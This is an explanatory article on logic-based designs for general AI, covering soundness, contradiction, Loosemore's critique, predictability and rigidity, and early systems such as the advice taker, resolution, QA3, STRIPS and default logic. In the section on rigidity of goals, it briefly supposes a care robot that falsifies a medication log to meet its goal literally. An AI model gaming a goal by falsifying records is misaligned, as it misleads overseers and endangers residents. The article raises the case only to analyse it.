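# Logic-based designs for artificial general intelligence: clear symbols, truth-preserving inference and the question of rigidity

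## What a logic-based general intelligence is

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and act competently across the whole range of tasks that people handle. A logic-based AGI stores its knowledge as statements in a formal language, written in symbols that a person can read. It derives new statements only by rules of inference that guarantee a true conclusion when the premises are true.

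The computer scientist John McCarthy (1988) called the logic-based design the most straightforward approach to artificial intelligence. He dated his own proposal to 1960 and found the idea already implicit in Leibniz and Boole. Most AI research has gone into narrower work such as planning. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, logical ideas have shaped the field throughout its history, and interest in generally intelligent agents never went away.

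Neural networks, which today's leading AI systems run on, instead store what they have learned in very large collections of numbers, few of which a reader can interpret. Advocates of logic-based designs have long argued that readable symbols and sound rules make a machine predictable. Critics reply that the same features make it rigid. Both "predictable" and "rigid" have several meanings, and distinguishing them requires some basic logic.

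### A care robot and its two sentences

Imagine a robot that helps out in a care home. Its designers have given it two sentences:

1. Prescribed(aspirin, ann)
2. For every x and y: if Prescribed(x, y), then MayGive(x, y)

Sentence 1 states that a doctor has prescribed aspirin to a resident called Ann. Sentence 2 is a general rule that the robot may give people whatever a doctor has prescribed to them. The robot derives MayGive(aspirin, ann) from these two sentences.

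The basic symbols here are aspirin, ann, Prescribed and MayGive. Each is a knowledge atom, a symbol that stands for one thing, property or relation. (Logic textbooks use "atom" for a complete minimal statement, such as Prescribed(aspirin, ann).) A proposition is a statement built from atoms. It can be true or false or, in some systems, true to a degree. The knowledge base is the stored set of propositions that the system takes as known. For this robot, it contains sentences 1 and 2.

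An interpretation maps the symbols to things and so determines which propositions are true. In the interpretation the designers intend, ann stands for a particular woman, aspirin for a drug, and Prescribed for the set of all drug-and-person pairs in which a doctor has prescribed that drug to that person. Prescribed(aspirin, ann) is true exactly when the pair of aspirin and Ann belongs to that set.

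But nothing inside the machine determines that choice. For example, aspirin could stand for the number 3, ann for 7, Prescribed for "is less than" and MayGive for "is at most". Sentence 1 would then mean that 3 is less than 7, and sentence 2 that if one number is less than another, it is at most the other. Both are true, and so is the derived sentence, that 3 is at most 7.

An inference is truth-preserving, or sound, when its conclusion is true in every interpretation in which its premises are true, including unintended ones. The robot's inference meets this condition, which can be checked without any knowledge of medicine. In any interpretation that makes sentence 2 true, every pair in the Prescribed set also belongs to the MayGive set. If sentence 1 is true as well, the pair that (aspirin, ann) picks out is in the Prescribed set, so it is in the MayGive set too.

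The method works on a computer because it does not depend on subject matter. The textbook chapter *5.1 Propositions* distinguishes a human's view of meaning from a computer's. The designer picks a world to describe and knows what each symbol means in it, while the computer has only the knowledge base. The computer's answers hold in every world where the knowledge base is true, so they hold in the designer's world if the knowledge base is true there.

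The program that derives conclusions is the inference engine. The lecture slides *Logical agents* distinguish the knowledge base, which holds content about a particular domain, from the engine, which holds algorithms that suit any domain. Replacing the care-home sentences with sentences about electrical wiring would not change the engine.

Poole, Mackworth and Goebel describe one of the simplest engines in *Computational Intelligence*. It works on rules without variables, so x and y in the robot's sentence 2 must first be replaced with every combination of aspirin and ann. This gives four rules, of which only the one about giving aspirin to Ann is useful. The engine starts with an empty set of derived propositions. It repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions are all in the set and whose conclusion is not, and adds that conclusion. A fact counts as a rule with no conditions, so the engine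 adds Prescribed(aspirin, ann) first. That satisfies the condition of the useful rule, so it adds MayGive(aspirin, ann) next. No other rule then qualifies, and the engine stops.

Both stored sentences are true in some interpretations where another resident, Bob, may be given aspirin and in others where he may not, so neither MayGive(aspirin, bob) nor its denial follows from them. The logic so far does not settle whether the robot should treat this lack of an answer as a prohibition, so its designers have to decide.

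### False premises and contradictory ones

Soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the premises are true. Suppose a nurse enters Ann's name on a prescription meant for Anna in the next room. Sentence 1 is now false in the intended interpretation, but the engine derives MayGive(aspirin, ann) as before, and the robot offers Ann a drug that nobody prescribed for her, even though every inference step was valid. *5.1 Propositions* notes that a designer who tells the system lies loses the guarantee that its answers are true. The guarantee is also lost with the general rule in sentence 2, which is false as it stands because prescriptions have exceptions, such as an allergy the doctor did not know about.

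A false sentence damages only the conclusions that rest on it. A contradiction is far worse, at least in classical logic, the standard system of the textbooks. Suppose a second nurse notices the mix-up and enters a correction without deleting the original, so that the knowledge base contains both Prescribed(aspirin, ann) and its negation. Then two lines are enough to show that Bob may have morphine:

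1. Prescribed(aspirin, ann); therefore Prescribed(aspirin, ann) or MayGive(morphine, bob).
2. Not Prescribed(aspirin, ann); therefore MayGive(morphine, bob).

Line 1 is sound because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Line 2 is sound because, if one side of a true "or" is false, the other side must be true. The same steps would prove any other proposition in place of the one about Bob and the morphine, a result logicians call explosion. Explosion is compatible with soundness, which requires only that no interpretation make the premises true and the conclusion false. No interpretation makes both a sentence and its negation true, so none makes these premises true. William of Soissons found the argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), though it is now named after the modern logician C. I. Lewis.

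For a computer with a large knowledge base this is a practical worry. Typing errors and conflicting sources put contradictions into databases all the time, and no general algorithm can detect every logical falsehood, so cleaning up the database cannot guarantee consistency. Paraconsistent logics block explosion, but each has some drawback. One of them, LP, allows a proposition to be both true and false. The step in line 2 then fails, as intended. But modus ponens, the step from "if A then B" and A to B, which is the one inference the care robot depends on, also fails, at least for LP's ordinary "if".

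The robot as first described is safe from all this simply because its language has facts and if-then rules but no word for "not", so nobody can enter a contradiction in it. Nobody can enter the second nurse's correction either. A general intelligence would surely need a more expressive language, which would make contradictions possible.

### The four rules

Two sentences about aspirin do not make a general intelligence. The most explicit account of what would make a full AGI design count as logical comes from a critic: Richard Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), described a class of designs that he named Canonical Logical AI, mainly in order to argue against them. His description has four features and two conditions, which condense into four rules:

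- Clear atoms: every knowledge atom stands for something in the world and has a readable meaning by itself. A thing in the world may not correspond only to a cluster of atoms that mean nothing singly.
- Propositional knowledge: the system's knowledge consists of propositions, which fixed logical machinery builds out of atoms, and each proposition can have a truth value or a degree of truth.
- Truth-preserving inference: the operations that produce new propositions from old ones preserve truth.
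- No hidden internal machinery: atoms and propositions may not contain active processes that make combinations of them behave in ways their meanings do not show.

The requirement that each atom have a clear meaning, also called transparent semantics, excludes most neural networks. A network might store Ann as a pattern over 500 units, and store Bob and the kettle as other patterns over the same units. In such a distributed representation, no single unit has a meaning of its own.

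A design can have perfectly readable labels and still break the ban on hidden machinery. Suppose the aspirin symbol were a small program that reacted to nearby symbols by strengthening some and suppressing others. Nobody could tell from the labels what would happen when Prescribed(aspirin, ann) and Prescribed(warfarin, ann) came together, because the outcome would depend on how the programs interacted. Loosemore's condition applies only to machinery that affects combinations in this way, so it still allows a date stamp or a probability to be attached to a proposition.

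The list allows degrees of truth, so a logic-based system can use probabilities. This widens the class well beyond classical logic and leaves "truth-preserving" rather loose. A rule applied to premises with values of 0.9 and 0.8 must give its conclusion some value, and the list does not specify which value would count as preserving truth.

All of this applies only to the core of the system. Loosemore allows other kinds of subsystem, such as a neural network that detects features in visual input. So the care robot may read bottle labels with a neural network, as long as the network gives the core a proposition such as Contains(bottle17, aspirin). This is sensible, since nobody has written down sentences that describe how a crumpled label looks in bad light. It also moves the Ann-and-Anna problem to the subsystems that supply the core's premises. If the network misreads the label, the core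 reasons validly from a false premise.

A Canonical Logical AI is a logic-based AI that also has an explicit system of goals. In Loosemore's description, the goals are statements in the same propositional form as the rest of the system's knowledge. The system breaks each goal into subgoals (for example, "Ann has taken her aspirin" becomes find the bottle, fetch water and go to Ann's room), and a utility function assigns each state of the world a number for how preferable it is. The system then seeks to maximise expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each state is. Loosemore traces this arrangement back to the goal-planning programs of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon.

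### What "predictable" can mean

Ordinary users already mean more than one thing by "predictable". For *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), researchers asked 20 online workers what it means to understand an AI system, and a majority brought up prediction unprompted. They then asked another 20 what it means to feel that one can predict how such a system behaves, and sorted the answers into epistemic, aleatory and effective predictability. One participant would not trust a system that behaved randomly unless it was "controlled random", like a program that picks at random from a given set of pictures. A user of that program can know every picture it might show without knowing which comes next. The samples are small, and they concern feelings of predictability.

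For a logic-based system, three kinds of prediction come apart.

Before running the system, one can know the limits of what it can conclude. Say the care home has 40 residents and a stock of 300 medicines, which makes 12,000 possible permissions of the form MayGive(medicine, resident). If the knowledge base holds 90 prescriptions and the single rule, the robot will derive exactly 90 permissions. The textbook chapter *5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* defines the two properties that make this possible in general. A proof procedure is sound if everything it derives is a logical consequence of the knowledge base, and complete if it can derive every such consequence. Proving soundness mostly means checking the inference rules one at a time, because if none of them can lead from truth to falsehood, no chain of them can either. But the limit is only as reliable as the premises, and in classical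 logic a contradictory knowledge base sets no limit, because everything follows from it.

One can also read off what each element contributes. Some philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine, wanted to tidy natural language into a form whose logical structure is plain, and formal languages achieve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) includes a proof that every formula breaks down into its parts in exactly one way, and a theorem that the truth of a sentence depends only on the things under discussion and on what the symbols in that sentence stand for. An engineer can therefore find out what sentence 2 does for the robot by reading that sentence. But the engineer cannot see what a million such sentences jointly imply just by reading them. The usual axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and mathematicians are still working out their consequences.

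Predicting which conclusion the system will reach, and when, is harder still. The logic determines what an engine may derive but not the order in which it derives things. (*5.3 Propositional Definite Clauses* defines a proof procedure as a "possibly non-deterministic" algorithm.) The order hardly matters for the care robot, since its simple engine ends with the same set of propositions whichever rule it picks first. It matters a lot in full first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", where a search for a proof that does not exist may run forever, and no general method can tell in advance which searches will. A real machine has to give up at some point, and Loosemore points out that its conclusions can then depend on exactly where it gave up. A robot with one second to think might fail to find a permission on Monday but find it on Tuesday because someone had stored the sentences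 in a different order overnight.

Such cut-offs do not by themselves make the system unsound, because a search that stops early can miss valid conclusions but does not add invalid ones. Soundness is at risk when the system treats its failure to find a proof as information and acts on it, which a robot that must act within a second can hardly avoid.

A coarser kind of forecast ignores the reasoning and predicts only the outcome. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues for making this the priority. It gives the example of six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One system's failures track how winding the road is, so a passenger can tell beforehand which trips to avoid, while other systems fail in no pattern that a simple formula can capture. The paper describes full verification of general-purpose systems as no longer feasible. It calls anticipating every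 step impractical and possibly undesirable, since people want such systems to produce things they could not have produced themselves.

This approach does not require readable symbols. A neural network whose failures follow a pattern can be more predictable in this sense than a theorem prover whose running time is hard to predict. The claim that logical systems are predictable is therefore nearly provable if it is about the limits of what they can conclude, plausible if it is about understanding their parts by reading them, and doubtful if it is about what the machine will do at a particular time.

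### Three kinds of rigidity

The term "rigid" also needs clarifying. People use it for at least three different criticisms of logic-based systems, and one can apply to a system without the others.

Rigidity of parts means that an atom or rule contributes the same thing in every context. Formal languages have this by construction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of classical logic, no symbol has more than one use, so there is no counterpart to the English word "bank", which can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. This rigidity causes problems in sentences about what people know. If aspirin and acetylsalicylic acid are the same substance, the logic lets one name replace the other anywhere. Yet Ann's daughter may know that Ann takes aspirin and not know that Ann takes acetylsalicylic acid. Classical first-order logic assumes that its language has no such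 contexts, but the care robot would encounter them on its first morning.

Rigidity of conclusions means that the system does not reconsider a conclusion once it has drawn it. Loosemore writes of "the rigidity and certainty of conclusions, once arrived at". Part of this rigidity follows from a theorem of classical logic called Weakening: whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when one adds more premises. Adding an allergy to Ann's record therefore cancels no earlier conclusion. But the theorem covers only additions. If someone removes a premise, the conclusions that rested on it lose their support, and Loosemore grants that engineers routinely let their systems retract knowledge. He objects to a system that never considers that its own reasoning went wrong, which Weakening does not require.

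Rigidity of goals means that the system pursues a goal as written, even if its designers meant something else. A robot given the goal "the log shows no missed doses" may falsify the log because that is easier than persuading Ann. Loosemore's example comes from two writers on AI risk, Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who imagine a "Golem Genie" that recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. He treats the genie's literal-mindedness as a case of rigid conclusions. This is contestable, because a machine could revise every belief it holds, including its beliefs about what its designers wanted, and still pursue the same goal. This rigidity also doesn't require logic, since a neural network whose training rewards a fixed score can pursue that score just as literally.

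Rigidity is part of what the advocates want. A reader can tell what a rule contributes because it contributes the same thing everywhere, so this kind of predictability consists of rigidity in the parts. Weakening is also useful, because nobody has to recheck a derivation each time the knowledge base grows. Rigid goals are harder to defend, although a machine that reinterpreted its instructions whenever it saw fit would also be worrying.

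"The case for rigidity" can mean the argument that logic-based systems are rigid and therefore unfit for a world full of exceptions, vague words and badly worded instructions. It can also mean the argument that rigidity is a merit, because people can check parts that never change their meaning and conclusions that are never withdrawn. The two arguments are compatible, since a system might be rigid in just the way its critics describe and be worth having for that reason.

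## 1958–1971: The first programs that reason by proof

In November 1958, at a symposium in Teddington, England, John McCarthy described a general machine that would reason by proof. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) called it the advice taker. Programs that found proofs already existed: Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw had one for logic, and Herbert Gelernter had one for geometry. Those programs used formal language only for the subject matter, and their methods for finding proofs were written in the code. McCarthy wanted to express as much of the methods as possible in sentences too, so that a person could improve the machine's behaviour by telling it things.

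McCarthy began his argument with learning. A program that changes itself by trial and error has to search an enormous space of possible programs, almost none of which do anything interesting, and a small improvement in behaviour seldom corresponds to a small change in the code. McCarthy compared this to mutating an animal by altering a blueprint, which would usually produce a wart or parts that didn't meet. Arthur Samuel's draughts program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but no existing scheme could discover an abstract principle of play. McCarthy thought a program must be able to accept such a principle from a teacher before it could find one for itself.

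McCarthy granted that commands run faster and assume no prior knowledge. But a machine can combine a fact with what it already knows, the fact's meaning depends little on when someone states it, and the teacher need not know much about the machine's current state.

The advice taker was to work in a cycle. An "immediate deduction routine" takes a short list of premises and writes down everything that follows from them in one step. Some conclusions are imperatives of the form do(something), which the program carries out. The routine contains no knowledge of the subject and should never run on the whole memory at once, because that would take too long. McCarthy placed "the intelligence, if any" in the procedures that choose the routine's premises.

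### From the desk to the airport

His example is a man at his desk at home who wants to get to the airport. In slightly tidied notation, with an arrow for "if … then", the premises are:

- 1–5: at(I, desk); at(desk, home); at(car, home); at(home, county); at(airport, county).
- 6: at(x, y) and at(y, z) → at(x, z).
- 7: walkable(x), at(y, x), at(z, x) and at(I, y) → can(go(y, z, walking)). Within a walkable place, I can walk from where I am to anywhere else in it.
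- 8: drivable(x), at(y, x), at(z, x), at(car, y) and at(I, car) → can(go(y, z, driving)).
- 9–10: walkable(home); drivable(county).
- 11: did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y). After going somewhere, I am there.
- 12: want(at(I, airport)).
- 13: If x makes action y possible, and doing y brings about z, then canachult(x, y, z). McCarthy's odd word abbreviates "can achieve ultimately".
- 14: canachult(x, y, z) and canachult(z, u, v) → canachult(x, prog(y, u), v), where prog(y, u) means doing y and then u.
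- 15: x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w) and want(w) → do(y). If x is true and a two-step plan leads from x to something I want, do its first step.

Premises 2, 3, 7 and 9 establish that a man at his desk can walk to his car, and premise 11 that he will then be at the car. Premise 13 combines these into the statement that walking from the desk gets him to the car. Premises 3, 4, 5, 8 and 10 do the same for the drive, again using 11 and 13. Premise 14 links the two trips. Since the man is at his desk (1) and wants to be at the airport (12), premise 15 yields do(go(desk, car, walking)), and the program gives or carries out that order. As printed, premise 15 covers only two-step plans, so it does not order the drive once he reaches the car. McCarthy noted that he still had to work out how single actions fit in.

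McCarthy tentatively proposed a filing system for finding these premises among everything the machine knows. The program first looks for anything filed under want(at(I, airport)), then under the more general want(at(I, x)), where the rules about travel would be, and then under want(x), where premises 13 to 15 would be.

In the printed discussion, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He objected that "at" is not transitive if it means "close to", because a chain of close neighbours would then make everything close to everything. McCarthy replied that he meant only the relation between a place and a part of it. The dispute does not affect the derivation, which never uses premise 6, the statement that "at" is transitive.

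Bar-Hillel's next, better objection was that "Walk to your car" does not follow in any serious sense from a wish to be at the airport, since a taxi might be cheaper, the man might cancel his flight, and the example ignores time. McCarthy answered that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed". That is a fair defence of the derivation, but the fault then lies in premise 15, which is bad advice. If someone adds the facts about taxis, the program will derive an order to call one as well as the order to walk to the car, and the premises give no way to choose between them.

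Bar-Hillel's major objection, by his own account, was about relevance. He doubted that any program could separate the facts in the universe that bear on a problem from all the others. McCarthy thought that the conceptual difficulties already appeared in examples as small as his, and that once they were solved there, increasing the complexity would be easy. The computer scientist Oliver Selfridge said he had never heard of anyone drawing correct conclusions from correct premises, and that the test of the program was whether its author could change it until it worked.

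In the MIT progress report *Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Marvin Minsky wrote that Minsky and a colleague had begun coding a version of the program, starting with routines for goals and subgoals. They planned to write it in LISP, the programming language McCarthy's group was developing.

### Resolution

The advice taker needed a good general rule of inference. In 1965, Robinson's *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* introduced one that is sufficient by itself for all of first-order logic. Logicians had traditionally kept each step of a proof small enough for a person to see at a glance that it was correct. Robinson pointed out that a computer doesn't need such small steps, because a rule for machines only has to be sound and a program has to be able to check each use of it.

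Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". The care robot's rule becomes "not Prescribed(x, y), or MayGive(x, y)". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, resolution strikes out that pair and merges what is left. For example, it derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". This is sound because if A is true, the second clause requires C, and if A is false, the first requires B.

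When the statements contain variables, the program first has to make them match. Robinson's unification algorithm compares the two expressions from left to right until it finds a difference. If one side has a variable there and the other has a term that does not contain that variable, the algorithm substitutes the term for the variable everywhere and continues. Otherwise it reports that no match exists. If it succeeds, the result is the most general match, which restricts the variables no more than necessary.

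To prove a statement, the program assumes its denial and looks for a contradiction. Suppose a nurse asks whether there is anything the robot may give Ann:

1. Prescribed(aspirin, ann).
2. Not Prescribed(x, y), or MayGive(x, y).
3. Not MayGive(u, ann). This is the denial: whatever u is, the robot may not give it to Ann.
4. Not Prescribed(u, ann). This comes from 2 and 3, with u for x and ann for y.
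5. The empty clause, from 1 and 4, with aspirin for u.

The empty clause has no alternatives left, so no interpretation makes it true. Each step preserved truth, so lines 1, 2 and 3 cannot all be true. Whenever the robot's two sentences are true, the denial is false, and there is something the robot may give Ann.

Resolution saves work because line 4 covers every possible u at once. Older procedures substituted names for variables first and then looked for contradictions. In a home with 300 medicines and 40 residents, substituting all 340 names for each variable in line 2 gives 115,600 copies of the rule, nearly all of them useless. Resolution needs only one step for one of Robinson's own examples, which he judged infeasible for the older method.

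Resolution proofs are somewhat harder to read. Robinson proved a small theorem of algebra in three resolution steps, and remarked that a human mind cannot grasp such steps in one act. The atoms are as clear as before, and a patient person can check each step, but the proof no longer proceeds the way a person would reason.

### Searches that may never end

Robinson also proved that resolution is complete for refutation, meaning that resolving every pair of clauses in a contradictory set, then every pair in the enlarged set, and so on, eventually produces the empty clause. So if a sentence follows from the knowledge base, the program will find a proof. If it does not follow, the program may reach a round that adds nothing new, and can then answer "no", or it may run forever. In Robinson's example, the premises are that zero is a natural number and that the successor of any natural number is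 a natural number. The procedure derives that 1 is a natural number, then 2, then 3, without end.

He found a principle for recognising this case and stopping. But no collection of such principles can cover every case. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can always tell whether a sentence follows in first-order logic. In the usual argument, first-order sentences describe a program's starting state and the effect of each instruction, so that "this program stops" follows from them exactly when the program does stop. A general test for "does not follow" would therefore identify the programs that run forever. Suppose a program H could identify them. A program D could then take the text of any program, use H to find out whether that program stops when fed its own text, and do the opposite. Fed its own text, D would stop exactly when it does not stop, so H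 cannot exist.

First-order logic is semi-decidable, meaning that when a program is asked whether a sentence follows from a set of premises, it can confirm every "yes" but not every "no". As a result, no computable function of the question's size can limit the time needed to find a proof when one exists. If one could, a program would only need to search for that long and then answer "no", which would settle every question, and Church and Turing proved that no program can do that. Even a sound and complete program may therefore be unable to tell, after an hour without a proof, whether the sentence doesn't follow or the proof needs another minute.

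Even when a proof exists, it may take too many rounds of inference to reach. Suppose a program starts with ten clauses and every pair yields one new clause. After one round it has 55, after two 1,495, and after three more than 1.1 million. Real clauses do not all resolve with each other, but this kind of growth, called the combinatorial explosion, is common when a theorem prover runs without restrictions. Robinson therefore added principles for discarding clauses, such as any clause that a more general one already covers. These principles preserve soundness because they cannot turn a satisfiable set of clauses into a contradictory one. They reduced one example, which an earlier program had failed to finish in 21 minutes, to an obvious contradiction in six deletions.

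### QA3: reading a plan off a proof

Knowing that the robot may give Ann something is of little use without knowing what. Cordell Green of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) solved this problem in a program called QA3. In *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, Green (1969) attached an extra item, the answer literal, to the denial. In the refutation above, line 3 would carry the tag ANSWER(u). Every substitution in the proof also applies to the tag, so by line 5 it reads ANSWER(aspirin).

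Green used the same device for plans by giving each statement a place for the state of the world in which it is true. AT(object, b, s1) puts an object at b in state s1. A second premise says that if the object is at b in any state s, it is at c in the state push(object, b, c, s), which is the state that results from pushing it there. A third does the same for a push from c to d. The question is whether there is a state in which the object is at d. The proof works backwards from the goal:

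1. Not AT(object, d, s). Tag: ANSWER(s).
2. Not AT(object, c, s). Tag: ANSWER(push(object, c, d, s)).
3. Not AT(object, b, s). Tag: ANSWER(push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s))).
4. The empty clause, from the first premise. Tag: ANSWER(push(object, c, d, push(object, b, c, s1))).

The last tag, read from the inside out, is a plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. QA3 generated 28 clauses before it found a plan in the same way for McCarthy's puzzle, in which a monkey must push a box under some bananas and climb on it.

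QA3 could give a sound answer that was useless as a plan. Green described an action that leads from state a to either b or c, with a different action leading from each of those to the goal. QA3 could prove that the goal was reachable, but its answer had the form "this sequence or that one", without specifying which. To get a plan that checks which state has been reached and then chooses the next action, Green had to add premises describing a test and a conditional.

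How long QA3 took depended heavily on how the premises were worded. Several people wrote premises for the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a stack of discs between pegs, and many versions produced no solution. With one good set of 13 premises, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle after generating 98 clauses and keeping 25, 12 of which the proof did not use. Green warned that a poor set could exhaust the available time and space, and he listed "no proof found" as a possible result alongside yes and no.

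Green's clearest case is a list-sorting program that QA3 was supposed to write. QA3 failed to do so in a reasonable time, although Green found a correct proof by hand using the same rule of inference. After he restated the problem with different premises, QA3 wrote the program. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, likewise complained that the efficiency of the approach in general was very sensitive to the choice of predicates. McCarthy had hoped that a teacher would need to know little about the program, but even with correct facts and sound inference, the teacher had to know how the search worked.

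### Shakey and what STRIPS gave up

Green's colleagues at SRI wanted plans that an actual robot could carry out. The robot was a cart the size of a small refrigerator, with bumpers, a range-finder and a television camera, that could roll between rooms and push large boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that the robot became known as Shakey because its camera shook so much when it moved.

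In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) identified two faults in Green's method. It mixed the search through possible actions with the search for proofs about a single state, which was grossly inefficient. It also needed separate premises for everything an action leaves unchanged, a difficulty known as the frame problem. If the robot crosses the room, the program may have to prove that each relevant box is still where it was, and prove it again after the next move.

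The STRIPS planner (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver; Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) used logic to describe a single state but no longer to derive one state from another. Each action has a precondition, a list of sentences to delete and a list to add. For pushing object k from m to n, the precondition is that the robot and k are both at m. The planner deletes the two sentences placing them at m and adds two placing them at n. Everything else in the model stays the same.

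Suppose the robot is at a, box B is at b, and the goal is to have B at a. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. If the theorem prover fails within a set amount of effort, the planner treats the unfinished proof as the "difference" between the present state and the goal, and looks for an action whose add list would help to complete it. Pushing B from b to a would help, but the robot must first be at b, so getting there becomes a subgoal. The resulting plan is to go from a to b and then push B to a. Giving up on a proof early is fairly harmless here because, although the planner might work towards something that is already true, stopping early does not make it add a false sentence to its model.

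STRIPS updates its model from one state to the next by what Nilsson and Fikes called an "extra-logical mechanism", and no theorem guarantees that the update preserves truth. If box B is pushed away from b with a cup on it, the model still has the cup at b unless someone put the cup's location on the delete list. This mechanism does let STRIPS drop a sentence that an action has made false, which adding premises to a classical knowledge base cannot do. Fikes and Nilsson later called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and credited Vladimir Lifschitz with giving it a satisfactory formal meaning years afterwards. Most research on automatic planning still built on it.

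A proof could not guarantee the real outcome of Shakey's plans, which often differed from the predicted one. The SRI team therefore wrote a monitor that worked out which sentences had to be true at each point in a plan for the remaining steps to succeed. After each action, the monitor checked whether the final goal already held, then checked the conditions for each step, working backward from the last. This let it skip steps that luck had made unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. It called for a new plan only when none of the conditions held. It accepted every sensor reading as true, so if the camera misplaced a box, Shakey planned with the box in the wrong place.

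## 1969–1991: Everyday knowledge and the limits of truth-preserving inference

Two years before STRIPS, McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to keep all reasoning about change inside logic. Their notation, the situation calculus, improved on the state terms that Green had used in QA3. A situation is the state of the whole world at one instant. A fluent is anything that can vary from one situation to the next, such as whether a door is open. The expression result(p, a, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out action a in situation s.

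Under one of their axioms, if a person in situation s is at a safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results from using the key. All of this is ordinary first-order logic, so a proof that a plan will work is as sound as any other proof.

### The frame problem

The problem appeared in McCarthy and Hayes's example of a telephone call, in which the caller plans to look up a number and then dial it. They assumed that the caller has a phone book and a telephone and that the other person is at home. These premises did not imply that the two would be in conversation, because they left open whether looking up the number would make the telephone disappear or the other person leave home. They fixed the proof by adding to the phone-book axiom that the caller still has the telephone and the other person is still at home after the lookup, and they admitted that the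 addition was "quite ad hoc".

They pointed out that with n actions and m fluents, a designer might have to write m times n such conditions. Suppose the care robot has five actions: enter Ann's room, open the curtains, fill the glass, switch on the lamp and close the door. It tracks five facts: whether it is in the room, and whether the curtains are open, the glass full, the lamp on and the door closed. Each action changes one fact, so five axioms describe all the changes. The other 20 pairs of action and fact each need an axiom such as "if the lamp is on in s, it is on in the situation that results from filling the glass". If the designers add a sixth fact, that Ann is asleep, they need five more axioms, even though none of the actions wakes her. With 50 actions, 200 facts and three changes per action, 150 axioms describe change and 9,850 describe what stays the same.

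These are frame axioms. The frame problem, which also affected Green's method, is how to avoid them. Philosophers later used the name for the wider puzzle of how a thinker can tell which facts matter. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* separates this puzzle from the technical problem, and the wider puzzle is closer to Bar-Hillel's objection to the advice taker.

McCarthy and Hayes sketched two possible solutions to the frame problem. One was to attach a group of fluents to a "frame", describe each action by the fluents it changes and presume the rest unchanged. STRIPS later did roughly this outside logic. The other was to let axioms describe what *normally* happens. They warned that these ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless", but much of the field worked on the second for the next twenty years.

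### Ann's allergy

The care robot has derived MayGive(aspirin, ann) from Ann's prescription and its one general rule. A nurse then enters the fact Allergic(ann, aspirin). Because of Weakening, the robot still derives MayGive(aspirin, ann). In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy called this property monotonicity and traced it to the form of proofs, since a proof from a few premises is also a proof from those premises and any others.

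The designers can try two things without leaving classical logic. They can add a rule that nobody may have a drug they are allergic to. The knowledge base then yields both MayGive(aspirin, ann) and its negation, so by explosion it also yields that Bob may have morphine. Or they can write the exception into the old rule, making it "if Prescribed(x, y) and not Allergic(y, x), then MayGive(x, y)". That is consistent, but the robot can no longer give a patient a prescribed drug until someone has entered that the patient is not allergic to it.

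There are many exceptions besides allergies. The tablets may be out of date, the night nurse may already have given the dose, or a second drug may react with the first. McCarthy and Hayes had met the same difficulty with their telephone call, which fails if someone has torn the page out of the telephone book, the company printed the wrong number, or the other person falls ill. McCarthy later named this the qualification problem. In his example, a rowing boat will get you across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, and you can always add more conditions.

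What the robot needs is nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Two versions became standard.

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, left the facts in first-order logic and added a new kind of rule, the default. For the robot it would read:

Prescribed(x, y) : M MayGive(x, y) / MayGive(x, y)

The part before the colon is the ordinary condition, and M means "it is consistent to believe". If a doctor has prescribed x to y, and nothing the robot believes rules out giving x to y, the robot concludes that it may. The rule that nobody may have a drug they are allergic to is encoded as a hard fact. Before the nurse's entry, nothing conflicts with MayGive(aspirin, ann), so the default applies. Afterwards, the robot can infer from the hard facts that it may not give Ann aspirin, so the default no longer applies. In Reiter's account, a default conclusion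 is a belief that later observations may overturn.

Which defaults apply depends on the robot's beliefs, which in turn depend on the defaults applied. Reiter therefore defined the resulting set of beliefs as a whole and called it an extension. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) describes an extension as a smallest set of sentences that contains all the hard facts, everything that follows by deduction from its own members, and the conclusion of every default whose condition is in the set and whose assumption the set does not contradict.

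McCarthy's version, circumscription, keeps the ordinary rules of inference and adds an assumption about the facts. In the form he settled on a few years later, the robot's rule would be "if Prescribed(x, y) and not Ab(x, y), then MayGive(x, y)", where Ab stands for "abnormal". Another rule makes any allergic pair abnormal. Circumscribing Ab means assuming that the only abnormal things are those that must be, given the facts. One then accepts whatever is true in all the minimal models, which are the interpretations that satisfy the facts and whose set of abnormal things could not be made smaller without violating them.

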